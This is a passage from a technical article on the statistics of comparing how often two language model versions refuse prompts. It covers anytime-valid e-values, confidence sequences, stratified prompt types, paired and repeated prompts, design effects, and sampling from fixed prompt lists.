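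Abraham Wald's 1947 test is a much older option for yes-or-no data. It ignores every pair in which both versions do the same thing and uses only how often B was the one that refused in the remaining pairs, so the shared refusal rate drops out of the calculation. Discarding the matching pairs slows the test very little when the difference is small. For refusal rates of 30% and 40%, the growth rate is 0.01096 per pair with Wald's method and 0.01102 with the e-value of Turner and colleagues. For rates of 10% and 60%, Wald's method is about 14% slower. Hao and colleagues prove more generally that, for a large class of one-parameter models, the growth rates of several types of e-value differ only by an amount proportional to the fourth power of the difference between the groups. For small differences, an evaluator can therefore choose whichever e-value is easiest to compute.

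### Unequal groups and the order of the data

The versions don't have to receive equal numbers of prompts. If the data arrive in blocks of n_A responses from A and n_B from B, m becomes the average of a and b weighted by n_A and n_B. In a canary test that sends one user in ten to version B, a natural block has nine responses from A and one from B. With the rates in the example, a bettor who knew them would need about 144 such blocks. That exposes only 144 users to version B instead of 264, but takes 1,440 responses in total instead of 528.

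The evaluator has to decide where a block ends without looking at the labels inside it, and a block doesn't count until it is complete. If each block is a pair of responses, one from each version, and 212 responses from A and 205 from B have arrived, the e-process uses 205 pairs and leaves out A's last seven responses until more arrive from B.

The order of the responses affects the result because each bet depends on the data before it. Two evaluators with identical final tables can get different e-values, so a log that stores only totals is not enough. Turner and colleagues did not have the order of births when they reanalysed SWEPIS, a Swedish trial of when to induce labour, so they simulated 1,000 possible orders. The investigators had stopped the trial early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the group induced at 42 weeks and none among 1,381 in the group induced at 41 weeks.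 Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but the early stopping makes it invalid. When Turner and colleagues built prior knowledge of the stillbirth rate and of the smallest relevant difference into the bets, the e-process reached 20 before the sixth stillbirth in all 1,000 simulated orders. Errors in language model responses can be similarly rare, and a good guess at their rate would help in the same way.

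### Why some standard Bayes factors are not e-values

The e-process in the one-version test was a Bayes factor. For two versions, Turner and colleagues show that none of the default Bayes factors that fit the two-sample design is a valid e-value. These defaults, which come from Gunel and Dickey's 1974 work on contingency tables, put one prior on the versions' separate probabilities under the alternative and another on their shared probabilities under the null hypothesis.

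The Gunel-Dickey Bayes factor can have an expected value above 1 even when the two versions are identical. With uniform priors and one yes-or-no response from each version, the Bayes factor is 1.5 if the responses differ and 0.75 if they agree. If both versions refuse exactly half of all prompts, the responses differ half the time, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. A bettor offered these payouts would gain 12.5% per pair on average. With three categories that are equally likely for both versions, the same calculation gives an expected value of 10/9, or about 1.11.

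The excess comes from the prior on the null hypothesis. If the shared refusal rate is zero, the responses always agree and the expected value is 0.75. The expected value averaged over the uniform prior is exactly 1, which is enough for a Bayesian who believes that prior. But an error guarantee has to hold at the model's actual refusal rate, rather than on average over possible rates.

The excess grows with the size of the table. With 100 responses from each version and a shared rate of one half, the expected value of the Bayes factor is about 1.88, so the general bound on the false positive rate at that look rises from 5% to 9.4%. The standard argument therefore no longer guarantees a rate of at most 5% for an evaluator who rejects at 20. The true rate may still be 5% or less, because the bound is often far above it.

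Giuffrida and colleagues explain that a Bayes factor is safe with any prior on the alternative hypothesis, but only if the prior on the null hypothesis brings the null's predictions as close as possible to the alternative's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The prior on the alternative therefore determines the prior on the null. This problem could not arise in the one-version test, because its null hypothesis contained a single set of probabilities and needed no prior. The e-value of Turner and colleagues looks very similar to a Bayes factor, but its denominator treats the two responses in a pair as independent draws from m. In a Bayes factor, A's response would change the prediction for B's.

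### Estimating the size of the difference

A developer usually wants to know how much more often B refuses than A. Three common measures of this are the risk difference, the relative risk and the odds ratio. If A refuses 30% of prompts and B refuses 40%, the risk difference is 10 percentage points and the relative risk is 0.40/0.30 = 1.33. The odds ratio divides B's odds of refusal, 0.40/0.60, by A's, 0.30/0.70, which gives 1.56.

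Turner and Grünwald (2022), in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, construct confidence sequences for all three from yes-or-no data. For the risk difference, they test each possible value δ separately. Many pairs of rates have a difference of δ (B's rate minus A's), so they use the pair closest to the current estimates in Kullback-Leibler divergence as the denominator, in place of m. If the estimates are 30% for A and 40% for B, the closest pair for δ = 0 is 35% and 35%, as in the original test. For δ = −5 points, it is about 37.7% for A and 32.7% for B. A pair of responses in which only B refuses has an e-value of 1.37 against δ = −5 points, compared with 1.23 against δ = 0. The confidence set contains every δ whose running product of e-values is still below 20.

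This construction is valid when the pairs of rates with a given contrast form a convex set. On a graph of B's rate against A's, a fixed risk difference or relative risk is a straight line, which is convex, but a fixed odds ratio is a curve, which is not. For values of φ above 1, Turner and Grünwald instead test "the odds ratio is at most φ", because the region under the curve is convex. For values below 1, they test "the odds ratio is at least φ". Each confidence set is therefore bounded on one side only. For example, if B refuses more than A, the evaluator can learn that B's odds of refusal are at least 1.2 times A's, but gets no upper limit.

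Turner and Grünwald worked out these sequences only for two categories and left larger tables to future work. The evaluator can run the method once each for refusals, compliance and errors, with the threshold raised to 60 as in the one-version case.

The alternative is a joint set for both versions. For each possible pair (θ_A, θ_B), the evaluator multiplies the one-version e-value of A's responses against θ_A by that of B's responses against θ_B, and keeps the pair if the product is below 20. This is valid because each candidate pair is a completely specified null hypothesis. As with one version, the set gives simultaneously valid intervals for any contrast, including two-sided intervals for the odds ratio and intervals for contrasts that combine categories, such as the change in the ratio of refusals to errors.

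*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) recommends a single set for a whole distribution on the grounds that it avoids the slack from dividing the error rate among the categories. For reporting a single category, however, separate sets can still be narrower, as they were for one version. In the chi-squared example, with 200 responses per version, A refused 30 prompts and B refused 44, a difference of 7 points. With uniform priors, the intervals for it are:

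| Method | Interval for B's refusal rate minus A's |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval, valid for one look | −1 to +15 points |
| Yes-or-no sets built in the same way, threshold 60 | −10 to +24 points |
| Joint set for all six probabilities, threshold 20 | −14 to +28 points |

The joint set carries a penalty for estimating four free probabilities, two per version, while each yes-or-no set carries a penalty for only two, and more data does not close the gap between these penalties. The separate intervals are therefore better for reporting each category's change, and the joint set is useful mainly for contrasts the evaluator did not choose in advance. All the intervals in the table include zero, so 200 responses per version are too few to detect a difference of this size with any of these methods.

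### Which version produced the next refusal

In live traffic, the two prompts in a pair arrive at different times, and refusal rates may change in between. For example, users might send more sensitive requests at night or after a news event. Lindon and Malek avoid this problem by looking only at the refusals and which version produced each one.

Suppose the system assigns every incoming prompt at random, to A with probability ρ_A and to B with probability ρ_B. At time t, A refuses with probability p_A(t) and B with probability p_B(t). The probability that a prompt arriving at time t goes to A and draws a refusal is ρ_A p_A(t), and for B it is ρ_B p_B(t). If we know that a refusal occurred, the probability that it came from B is

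ρ_B p_B(t) / [ρ_A p_A(t) + ρ_B p_B(t)].

Now assume that outside conditions multiply both refusal rates by the same factor c(t), so that p_A(t) = c(t) q_A and p_B(t) = c(t) q_B. The factor c(t) appears in every term and cancels. With r = q_B/q_A for the ratio of the refusal rates, what remains is

ρ_B r / (ρ_A + ρ_B r),

which does not depend on time. It doesn't matter whether the next refusal comes in a second or in an hour, or how many compliant responses come first.

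If the versions refuse equally often, r is 1 and the probability is ρ_B. The composite null hypothesis then reduces to a single known probability, set by the system that assigns the traffic, so the evaluator can apply the one-version test to the sequence of labels "from A" and "from B". If a fair coin assigns the traffic and A refuses 30 times and B 44 times, a uniform prior gives an e-value of 0.54 against equal rates. The confidence sequence for B's share of refusals runs from 41% to 76%, which corresponds to r between 0.70 and 3.2.

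The test of equality needs random assignment. If B received most of its traffic in the evening, when sensitive requests are more common, it would produce more refusals even if the versions were identical. The system also has to assign each prompt separately. If it assigns users instead, one person's forty refused requests all count towards the same version, and those labels are not independent.

Estimating r also requires assuming that the ratio of the two refusal rates stays constant while the rates themselves change. This assumption can't always hold. If B refuses twice as often as A, the ratio has to shrink whenever A's refusal rate exceeds 50%, because B cannot refuse more than 100% of prompts. In Lindon and Malek's simulated example, one group's success probability exceeds this limit, peaking at 1.09, because it is 0.4 multiplied by a factor that rises to about 2.72.

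The ratio also usually can't be constant for every category at once. Suppose there are no errors, and A refuses 10% of prompts in the morning and 40% in the evening, while B refuses 20% and 80%. The ratio for refusals is 2 at both times, but the ratio for compliance falls from 0.89 to 0.33. The evaluator can still test all three categories for equality, with a threshold of 60 for each, because equal versions have a ratio of 1 in every category at all times. To estimate a ratio, the evaluator should choose the category in which a constant ratio is most plausible.

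Because this test ignores responses outside the counted category, it loses more evidence when that category is common. For refusal rates of 30% and 40%, a bettor who knew the rates would need about 293 refusals, or about 836 responses, compared with 528 for the pair test. For small differences, the share of evidence lost is roughly the category's average rate. The test is therefore a good choice for errors at 5% or rarer, and a poor one for compliance at 60%.

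Lindon and Malek point out that many systems log an event when it happens and nothing when it doesn't, so the analyst has to infer from a missing entry that the event didn't occur. The next-event test avoids this inference because it needs only a record of the refusals or errors and the version that produced each one. The same formula applies when events arrive in continuous time, such as error messages from two groups of servers, but the evaluator then compares rates per second instead of probabilities per prompt.

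### Prompts of several types

A comparison of overall refusal rates can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless and half are harmful. Version A refuses 2% of the harmless prompts and 88% of the harmful ones, while version B refuses 8% and 82%. Both versions refuse 45% overall, so a test of overall refusal rates has no difference to detect, however long it runs. Yet B is worse on both types, since it refuses more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones.

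*Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (Turner and Grünwald, 2023) extends the two-sample e-value to such cases. The null hypothesis is that the versions have equal rates within every type, or stratum, though rates may differ between types. Each block contains responses from both versions to prompts of one type, and the evaluator keeps a separate pair of estimates and a separate e-process for each type. In the example, a bettor who knew all four rates and multiplied the e-values from both types would need about 220 pairs for the product to reach 20. The method makes no assumption about the order of the types, so all the harmful prompts can come first.

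Turner and Grünwald formulate the method for yes-or-no outcomes and say that it extends easily to any finite set of outcomes. The pair e-value for three categories fits into it without changes. The method suits a small number of types, because the evaluator has to learn new rates for each one.

Multiplying across types works well if the versions differ on most of them. If they differ on only one type in ten, the other nine tend to produce e-values below 1 while the evaluator learns their rates, which lowers the product. The evaluator can reduce this effect by betting only part of the money on each block. Betting a share w on a block with e-value E multiplies the total by 1 − w + wE, which has an expected value of at most 1 whenever E does. The share can depend on the results so far, so the evaluator can bet more on types where the evidence has been growing. Turner and Grünwald also consider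 switching entirely to the most promising type after some number of blocks. In one of their simulations, where both the baseline rates and the differences varied between types, every method that took the types into account had more power than the pooled test.

Evidence from one type of prompt can also improve the bets on another, which Turner and Grünwald call cross-talk. Suppose A refuses 2% of harmless prompts, 50% of borderline prompts and 88% of harmful ones, and the evaluator suspects that B's odds of refusal are 1.5 times A's for all three types, which would give B rates of about 3%, 60% and 92%. The evaluator can estimate this common odds ratio from all the prompts and use it to set the bets for a type with few responses. If the odds ratio in fact differs between types, the test becomes slower but keeps its error guarantee, because the bets still depend only on earlier data. An evaluator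 who is unsure whether to use cross-talk can divide the starting money between e-processes with and without it.

The stratified method also gives confidence sequences for yes-or-no outcomes, and the right one depends on the question. The most detailed report has one interval for each type. A developer who wants to promise that refusals have not risen by more than 5 points on any type needs an upper limit on the largest increase. To get one, the evaluator tests the claim that refusals rose by 5 points or more on at least one type, and uses the smallest of the types' e-values as the evidence against it. That minimum is a valid e-value because it can't exceed the e-value of a type where refusals did rise that much. The threshold stays at 20 however many types there are, but every type's e-value has to reach it.

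To set a lower limit on the largest increase, an evaluator combines the evidence from all the types, by multiplication or by one of the weighted schemes. Turner and Grünwald form an interval from an upper and a lower limit, each with a 5% chance of error, so the interval guarantees only 90% coverage. An evaluator who wants 95% should allow each limit a 2.5% chance of error and use a threshold of 40.

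The evaluator may instead want the average change across the prompts that real users send. Test sets often contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than live traffic, so the average should be weighted by the traffic, such as 95% harmless and 5% harmful. In the example with cancelling changes, these weights give an average increase in refusals of 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 6 = 5.4 points, although the increase in the evenly split test set is zero. To test a given average, Turner and Grünwald consider every combination of changes by prompt type that would produce it and use the smallest e-value against any of them. The method treats the weights as known, so an error in the traffic estimate shifts the result without widening the interval.

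## What reusing the same prompts does to the independence assumption

The guarantee of the two-sample e-value relies on A's and B's responses being independent. Turner and colleagues build this into their model by writing the joint probability of the data as A's probability times B's. Many evaluators instead give every prompt on a list to both versions, perhaps several times, and use the same list again for the next version. All the responses to a sensitive prompt then tend to resemble each other.

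How much reusing prompts harms the test depends on how the evaluator reuses them and on the exact null hypothesis. Giving each prompt once to both versions usually just makes the test too conservative. Counting five near-identical responses to one prompt as five independent ones can raise the false positive rate from a nominal 5% to above 50%.

### One response from each version

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts independently from a large pool and gives each one once to A and once to B. The paired table counts every combination of categories:

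| | B refuses | B complies | B makes an error | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 260 | 15 | 5 | 280 |
| A complies | 45 | 615 | 10 | 670 |
| A makes an error | 5 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Total for B | 310 | 640 | 50 | 1,000 |

Each prompt falls into exactly one of the nine cells, and the prompts are independent of one another, so the nine counts follow a multinomial model with nine categories. A's three totals also follow a multinomial model, as do B's, so the one-version confidence sequence still works for either version alone. But the two sets of totals are not independent of each other. If they were, both versions would refuse about 0.28 × 0.31 × 1,000 = 87 of the same prompts, but in the table they both refuse 260.

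B refuses 3 percentage points more often than A. To judge whether that is a lot, we need the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two independent samples it would be

√(0.28 × 0.72/1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69/1,000) = 2.04 points.

The paired calculation scores each prompt +1 if only B refuses, −1 if only A refuses, and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,000 prompts, 50 score +1 and 20 score −1, so the variance of the scores is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691, and the standard error of their average is √(0.0691/1,000) = 0.83 points. The 3-point difference is therefore 3.6 standard errors, compared with 1.5 when the evaluator ignores the pairing.

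Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the paired difference as the unpaired variance minus 2Cov/n, where Cov is the covariance between the two versions' average scores on each prompt and n is the number of prompts. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that both versions tend to refuse the same prompts. Randomness in the responses adds nothing to the covariance because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, two responses to a given prompt are independent if the models sample them separately.

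Pairing can also make an estimate less precise, if the two versions' outcomes are negatively correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the limits on the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. For refusal rates of 28% and 31%, the correlation can range from −0.42 to 0.93, and in the table it is 0.83. At the lower limit, the versions never refuse the same prompt, and the standard error is 2.43 points, larger than with separate prompts. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and a model and its modified successor should agree more than unrelated models do.

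### The two-sample e-value on shared prompts

When two versions answer the same prompts, marginal equality means that they have the same overall probabilities of refusal, compliance and error. Per-prompt equality is stronger because it requires those probabilities to match on every prompt. If version A refuses only medical questions and version B refuses only questions about weapons, marginal equality can still hold, but per-prompt equality does not.

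Some algebra shows what each hypothesis implies. Write f for the factor that the e-value assigns to A's response, so f(y) = a(y)/m(y), where a and b are the estimated probabilities and m is their average. Because a + b = 2m, B's factor is 2 − f(y). The e-value for a prompt is therefore f(Y_A) × (2 − f(Y_B)), where Y_A and Y_B are the two categories. Under marginal equality, f(Y_A) and f(Y_B) have the same expected value, μ. The expected value of the product f(Y_A) × f(Y_B) is μ² plus the covariance of the two factors, which gives

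expected e-value = 2μ − μ² − Cov(f(Y_A), f(Y_B)) = 1 − (1 − μ)² − Cov(f(Y_A), f(Y_B)).

The covariance is zero on separate prompts, and the expected value is at most 1, as before. On shared prompts, a positive covariance lowers the expected value and a negative covariance raises it, possibly above 1.

Under per-prompt equality with separately sampled responses, the covariance can't be negative. Let h(x) be the expected value of f for a response to prompt x, which is the same for both versions. The two responses are independent given the prompt, so the expected product of their f values on that prompt is h(x)². The covariance is therefore the average of h(x)² minus the square of the average of h(x), which is the variance of h across prompts.

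The guarantee holds for each prompt separately, because the expected e-value on prompt x is 1 − (1 − h(x))², which is at most 1. The prompts therefore don't need to be a random sample, and they can come in any order. The null hypothesis is the same as Turner and Grünwald's, with every prompt as its own stratum. Their method learns separate rates for each stratum, but one response per version is too little data for that. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the bets fit, so the evaluator can instead use one pair of estimates for all the prompts.

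The test loses power on paired responses. If a and b stay fixed throughout, the final e-value depends only on the table's marginal totals, not on which prompts both versions refused. For the 1,000 prompts, the best fixed choice in hindsight is to set a and b to the final proportions. Doing so from the start would give an e-value of about 3, far short of 20, although the observed difference is 3.6 standard errors from zero. If two identical versions always give the same response to the same prompt, no pair can increase the e-value, so the false positive rate is zero. Tests designed for paired data recover the lost evidence by focusing on the prompts where the responses differ.

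If the null hypothesis is only marginal equality, the test can fail in the other direction. Suppose there are two categories, and A refuses and B complies on half of the prompts, while the reverse happens on the other half. Both versions refuse 50% of prompts, so marginal equality holds. Let f be 1.5 for refusal and 0.5 for compliance, which corresponds to estimated refusal rates of 75% for A and 25% for B. The e-value is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 when A refuses and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when B refuses. The average is 1.25, which agrees with the formula, since μ is 1 and the covariance is −0.25.

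The two factors are equal on every prompt, so the test counts the same evidence twice. Each e-value is the square of the payoff from a single fair bet, so the total reaches 20 when the winnings from that bet reach √20, or about 4.5. With these stakes, the probability of ever reaching that threshold is between 15% and 22%, when it should be at most 5%.

Real versions are unlikely to be opposites, but A may refuse more often than B on some topics and less often on others. Suppose half of the prompts are medical and half are about computer security. A refuses 30% of the medical prompts and 10% of the security prompts, while B does the reverse. If the current estimates are 25% for A and 15% for B, the expected e-value is about 1.001 per prompt. Over 1,000 prompts with the same bets, that compounds to 2.7. In practice the estimates would drift towards 20% for both versions and the excess over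 1 would shrink, so the violation is mild. A rejection would be a false positive only for an evaluator who cares purely about overall rates, since the versions do behave differently on both topics.

An evaluator who gives both models the same prompts can use a bet that adds separate terms for the two models instead of multiplying them. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) do this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. For each prompt, they multiply the running total by 1 plus a function of one model's score minus the same function of the other's. If each model's scores have the same distribution, the two terms cancel on average, even when the models' scores on the same prompt are correlated.

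The joint confidence set for two versions has the opposite weakness because it multiplies A's one-version e-value by B's. Suppose both versions refuse the same half of all prompts, and both bettors put 75% on refusal. A shared refusal multiplies the total by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and shared compliance by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average is again 1.25 even though both candidate rates are correct. Here the failure comes from positive covariance, which we should expect. The evaluator can average the two running e-values instead of multiplying them, because an average of e-values is an e-value however strongly they depend on each other.

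All of this assumes that the versions sample separately. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) proposes having different models share a source of randomness, and reports that this needs up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on benchmark datasets. Such coupling normally makes the responses more alike, which lowers the two-sample e-value further. A judge can also create dependence if it reads both responses side by side and tends to label the more cautious one a refusal. This adds negative covariance, and the guarantee may then fail even under per-prompt equality. Judging each response separately avoids this.

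### Several responses to the same prompt

Language models usually sample their responses at random, so an evaluator may want several responses to each prompt. Let K be the number of responses per prompt from one version. Each response is scored 1 if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the overall refusal rate is p, each score has variance p(1 − p). The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

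The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. For one prompt there are K variances of p(1 − p) and K(K − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). Dividing by K² gives the variance of the prompt's average score:

p(1 − p)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If the responses were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/K. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. Averaging over N independent prompts divides both variances by N, so the design effect stays the same.

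With 200 prompts, five responses to each and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 1,000 responses are therefore equivalent to about 1,000/4.2 = 238 independent ones, and an evaluator who ignores the correlation reports a standard error about half as large as it should be. One response per prompt would give 200 independent responses, so the other 800 add the equivalent of only 38. More responses to the same prompts could not raise the total above the equivalent of N/ρ = 200/0.8 = 250.

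If a model samples its responses separately, ρ equals the variance of the prompts' refusal probabilities divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if every prompt has the same refusal probability, and 1 if the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses the rest. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ρ is 1/3. A second response to each prompt then cuts the variance of the estimated refusal rate by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

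Miller advises against trying to make results more stable by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. In an example with one-word answers, setting the temperature to zero turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other probability into 0. The responses become repeatable, but the variance between prompts triples, and repeating the prompts can't reduce that variance. The average may also change. If refusal probabilities were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the overall refusal rate would rise from 67% to 75%.

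Repeated runs at a temperature of zero produce nearly identical responses. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, calculates that treating its 6,750 runs as independent would make standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Models that judge responses also tend to repeat their ratings. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item gave less information than two independent ratings would.

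Reusing prompts does more harm in a sequential test than making an interval too narrow. Suppose version A refuses 20% of prompts, always the same ones, and the null hypothesis correctly states this rate. A bettor who puts 30% of the money on refusal and 70% on anything else multiplies it by 1.5 after a refusal and by 0.875 otherwise. With one response per prompt, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. With five identical responses per prompt, the multipliers become 1.5⁵ = 7.6 and 0.875⁵ = 0.51. Their average is 1.93, so the bettor's expected money nearly doubles with every prompt even though the null hypothesis is true.

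The total is now the fifth power of the winnings from a fair bet, so it reaches 20 when those winnings reach only 1.82. With these stakes, the probability of this is between 37% and 55%, and smaller stakes bring it close to 55%.

Dividing the counts by the design effect before running the test doesn't reliably make the test valid. The design effect corrects a variance, but an e-process must have an expected value of at most 1 at every step. The evaluator also has to estimate ρ separately for each category. Errors caused by random server faults may have a ρ near 0 and refusals a ρ near 1, so no single effective sample size fits all three counts.

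A safer method treats the prompt as the unit of observation. The evaluator chooses the bet before seeing any response to the prompt, calculates the multiplier for each of the five responses, and multiplies the total by their average. Four refusals and one compliant response would give (4 × 1.5 + 0.875)/5 = 1.375. Each multiplier has an expected value of 1, so their average does too, even if the responses are correlated, but the prompts still have to be independent draws.

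### Why the design effect misleads in comparisons

When both versions answer the same prompts, the variation between prompts largely cancels out of the difference. Widening the interval for B's refusal rate minus A's by the ordinary design effect therefore corrects it in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* (2026) makes this point about an experiment that gave the same prompts to several models. The paper applies a design effect of about 5.9 to its overall results but none to the comparisons between models.

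Suppose each version gives five responses to each of 200 prompts, the overall refusal rate is 30%, ρ = 0.8, and per-prompt equality holds. Treating all responses as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points for the difference in refusal rates, and applying the design effect raises it to 4.2 points. The correct standard error is 0.9 points, because only the randomness of the responses contributes to it, and that randomness accounts for a fraction 1 − ρ of the total variance.

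Extra responses are also more useful here than for a single rate. Under per-prompt equality, the variance of the difference falls in proportion to 1/K with no lower limit. If the difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt, that variation remains however often the evaluator repeats each prompt. The relevant correlation is therefore that of the differences between versions. Wang found on tests of correctness that the randomness of the responses usually adds more variance to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging repeated responses can help a lot.

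The two-sample e-value remains valid when prompts are repeated under per-prompt equality. Both versions have the same outcome probabilities on each prompt, so each new pair of responses has an expected e-value of at most 1, regardless of the earlier pairs. Repetition can cause false positives under marginal equality alone, where the probabilities match only on average across prompts. If B refuses a prompt that A accepts, the next four pairs are likely to show the same difference, and bets adjusted after the first pair will then increase the e-value even though the marginal probabilities are equal.

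### Different prompts that behave like copies

Two differently worded prompts can give nearly the same information. Ten rewordings of one request form a cluster, and the design effect applies with K as the cluster size. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

Even weak correlations matter in large clusters. Kotawala grouped a benchmark's questions by subject, with about 859 questions per subject, and calculated how strongly the differences between two models correlated within a subject. The median correlation was 0.001, but in clusters this large it nearly doubled the variance. If all the responses form a single cluster, for example because they depend on the same judge, extra data soon adds little. The formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*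 (2026) implies that with a correlation of 0.01, no number of judgments from one cluster provides more information than 100 independent ones.

Clusters are especially misleading when an evaluator is looking for something rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 prompts with no harmful response to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate. The calculation assumes approximately independent trials. If 300 prompts consist of 60 requests in five wordings each, and the model treats all five wordings alike, the chance of seeing no harmful response is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

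### Working through a fixed list

So far the prompts have come from a large pool. Many evaluators have a fixed list of, say, 1,000 prompts, and each prompt i has its own refusal probability p_i. There are three common ways to use such a list:

| Procedure | What is random | Does the one-version multinomial test keep its guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws with replacement | The prompts and the responses | Yes, for the average rates on the list |
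| One pass in random order | The order and the responses | Not in general, unless the odds change as the list runs down |
| One pass in a fixed order | Only the responses | No, if the test treats early responses as typical of the whole list |

Drawing with replacement keeps every prompt available for every draw, so the same prompt can come up twice without violating independence. The multinomial model holds exactly, as it does for random draws from a large pool. However, the evaluator has to generate a new response each time, because reusing stored responses would make the test describe those responses instead of the model's probabilities.

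*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for the average score on such a list. The method also lets the evaluator use predictions from earlier models' results to choose informative questions more often, and it stays valid if those predictions are wrong. In the paper's experiments, choosing every question with equal probability sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules.

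Drawing with replacement wastes effort when the list is short, since some prompts come up repeatedly before others come up at all. A single pass in random order avoids this, but the odds change as prompts are used up. Suppose the model's behavior is completely repeatable, and it refuses exactly 200 of the 1,000 prompts. If the first 500 prompts contain 90 refusals, the other 500 must contain 110, so the chance that the next response is a refusal is 22%. A bettor who still gets odds based on 20% can profit by betting on whichever category has appeared less often than expected so far.

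The remedy is to recalculate the probabilities before each draw. To test the claim that the list contains 200 refusals, Ryu and Wornell replace the overall proportion of refusals with the proportion that would remain among the unused prompts if the claim were true. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) instead uses a prior over the possible totals. A total leaves the confidence set once the data make it 20 times less probable than it was under the prior. Any prior that gives every total some probability works, because the guarantee comes entirely from the random order of the prompts.

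Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the three-category case with an urn of 300 red, 600 green and 100 purple balls. After about 300 draws, the confidence set leaves little doubt that most of the balls are green, and after all 1,000 it contains only the true totals. In a two-color urn with 650 green balls, it takes 61 draws to show that green is the majority and 260 to reject the claim that at most 550 are green.

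The advantage of sampling without replacement grows as the evaluator uses more of the list. It is negligible for the first few dozen prompts out of 1,000, but at the halfway point the standard error is about 30% smaller than with replacement. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) derives intervals for evaluators who fix the sample size in advance and whose lists have a finite number of categories. It also derives a lower limit on how narrow any such interval can be.

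A confidence set that shrinks to a single point gives only the number of refusals in one run. If the model samples its responses at random, a second run could give a different number, so the underlying refusal probabilities remain somewhat uncertain even after the last prompt.

A pass in a fixed order gives even less basis for inference. If the list begins with 300 harmful prompts, the first 300 responses describe the model's behavior on harmful prompts, and an evaluator who stops there has learned nothing about the rest. Comparing two versions is safer, because the two-sample e-value is valid under per-prompt equality in any order. But if the evaluator stops early without a rejection, the versions may still differ on the prompts that were never reached. Shuffling the list beforehand is easy and removes the problem.

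### Why repeated runs of a list vary so little

Suppose an evaluator runs all 1,000 prompts once, then does it again with the same version. Most people would use the multinomial model to predict how much the number of refusals should change. That prediction is too large. With separately sampled responses, the variance of the number of refusals is the sum of the variances for the individual prompts:

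Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = N p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average refusal probability. The first term on the right is the multinomial variance. The second subtracts the differences between prompts, which don't change from one run to the next. Wang uses the same decomposition to separate the variation due to the choice of questions from the variation due to random responses.

For example, suppose the AI model refuses 200 of 1,000 prompts with probability 95%, 700 with probability 2% and 100 with probability 50%. The expected number of refusals is 254. The multinomial model predicts a standard deviation of 13.8 refusals between runs, but the actual value is 6.9. The 100 borderline prompts are a tenth of the list but contribute slightly more than half of the actual variance. If every response were repeatable, the number of refusals would be the same in every run.

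A rise in the count from 254 to 280 after an update is therefore stronger evidence of a change than the multinomial model suggests. The difference between two runs of the same version has a standard deviation of about 9.8, so a rise of 26 is 2.7 standard deviations. Under the multinomial model, the standard deviation would be 19.5, and the same rise would be only 1.3 standard deviations.

### The list or the wider population

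The smaller variance is correct only for conclusions about the list itself. Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population and asks how the model would score on that population. Another sample would contain more or fewer sensitive requests, so the variation between prompts counts as uncertainty again. If the list really is such a sample and each prompt appears once, the full multinomial variance applies again.

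Kotawala also takes the population view and argues that without it, the gap between two models on the given prompts is a fixed quantity that needs no hypothesis test. This is correct if responses are repeatable. If the versions in the 1,000-prompt table always give the same response to the same prompt, B's refusal rate on this list is exactly 3 points higher, and the standard error of 0.83 points applies only to the population. If responses are random, even a difference on this list can be due to chance, so a test is still useful.

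For random responses, the standard error for the list is between 0 and 0.83 points, and an evaluator with one response per prompt can't tell where in that range it falls. They need at least two responses per prompt from each version to separate the two sources of variation. Even then, the average of a few responses contains random noise, which makes the prompts look more different than they are. Wang subtracts an estimate of this noise. In a check with five responses per question, the uncorrected estimate of the variation between questions was wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

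Whether to draw conclusions about the fixed list or about the population of prompts depends on how the result will be used. Wang compares conclusions about a fixed list to a driving test with published questions, where the goal is to know those particular answers. Such conclusions also suit a company that has promised never to comply with 50 specific requests. A developer who wants to know whether users will meet more refusals needs conclusions about the population, so the list has to resemble what users send. A list written by hand is not a random sample of any population, and neither a larger K nor a better test can correct for that.

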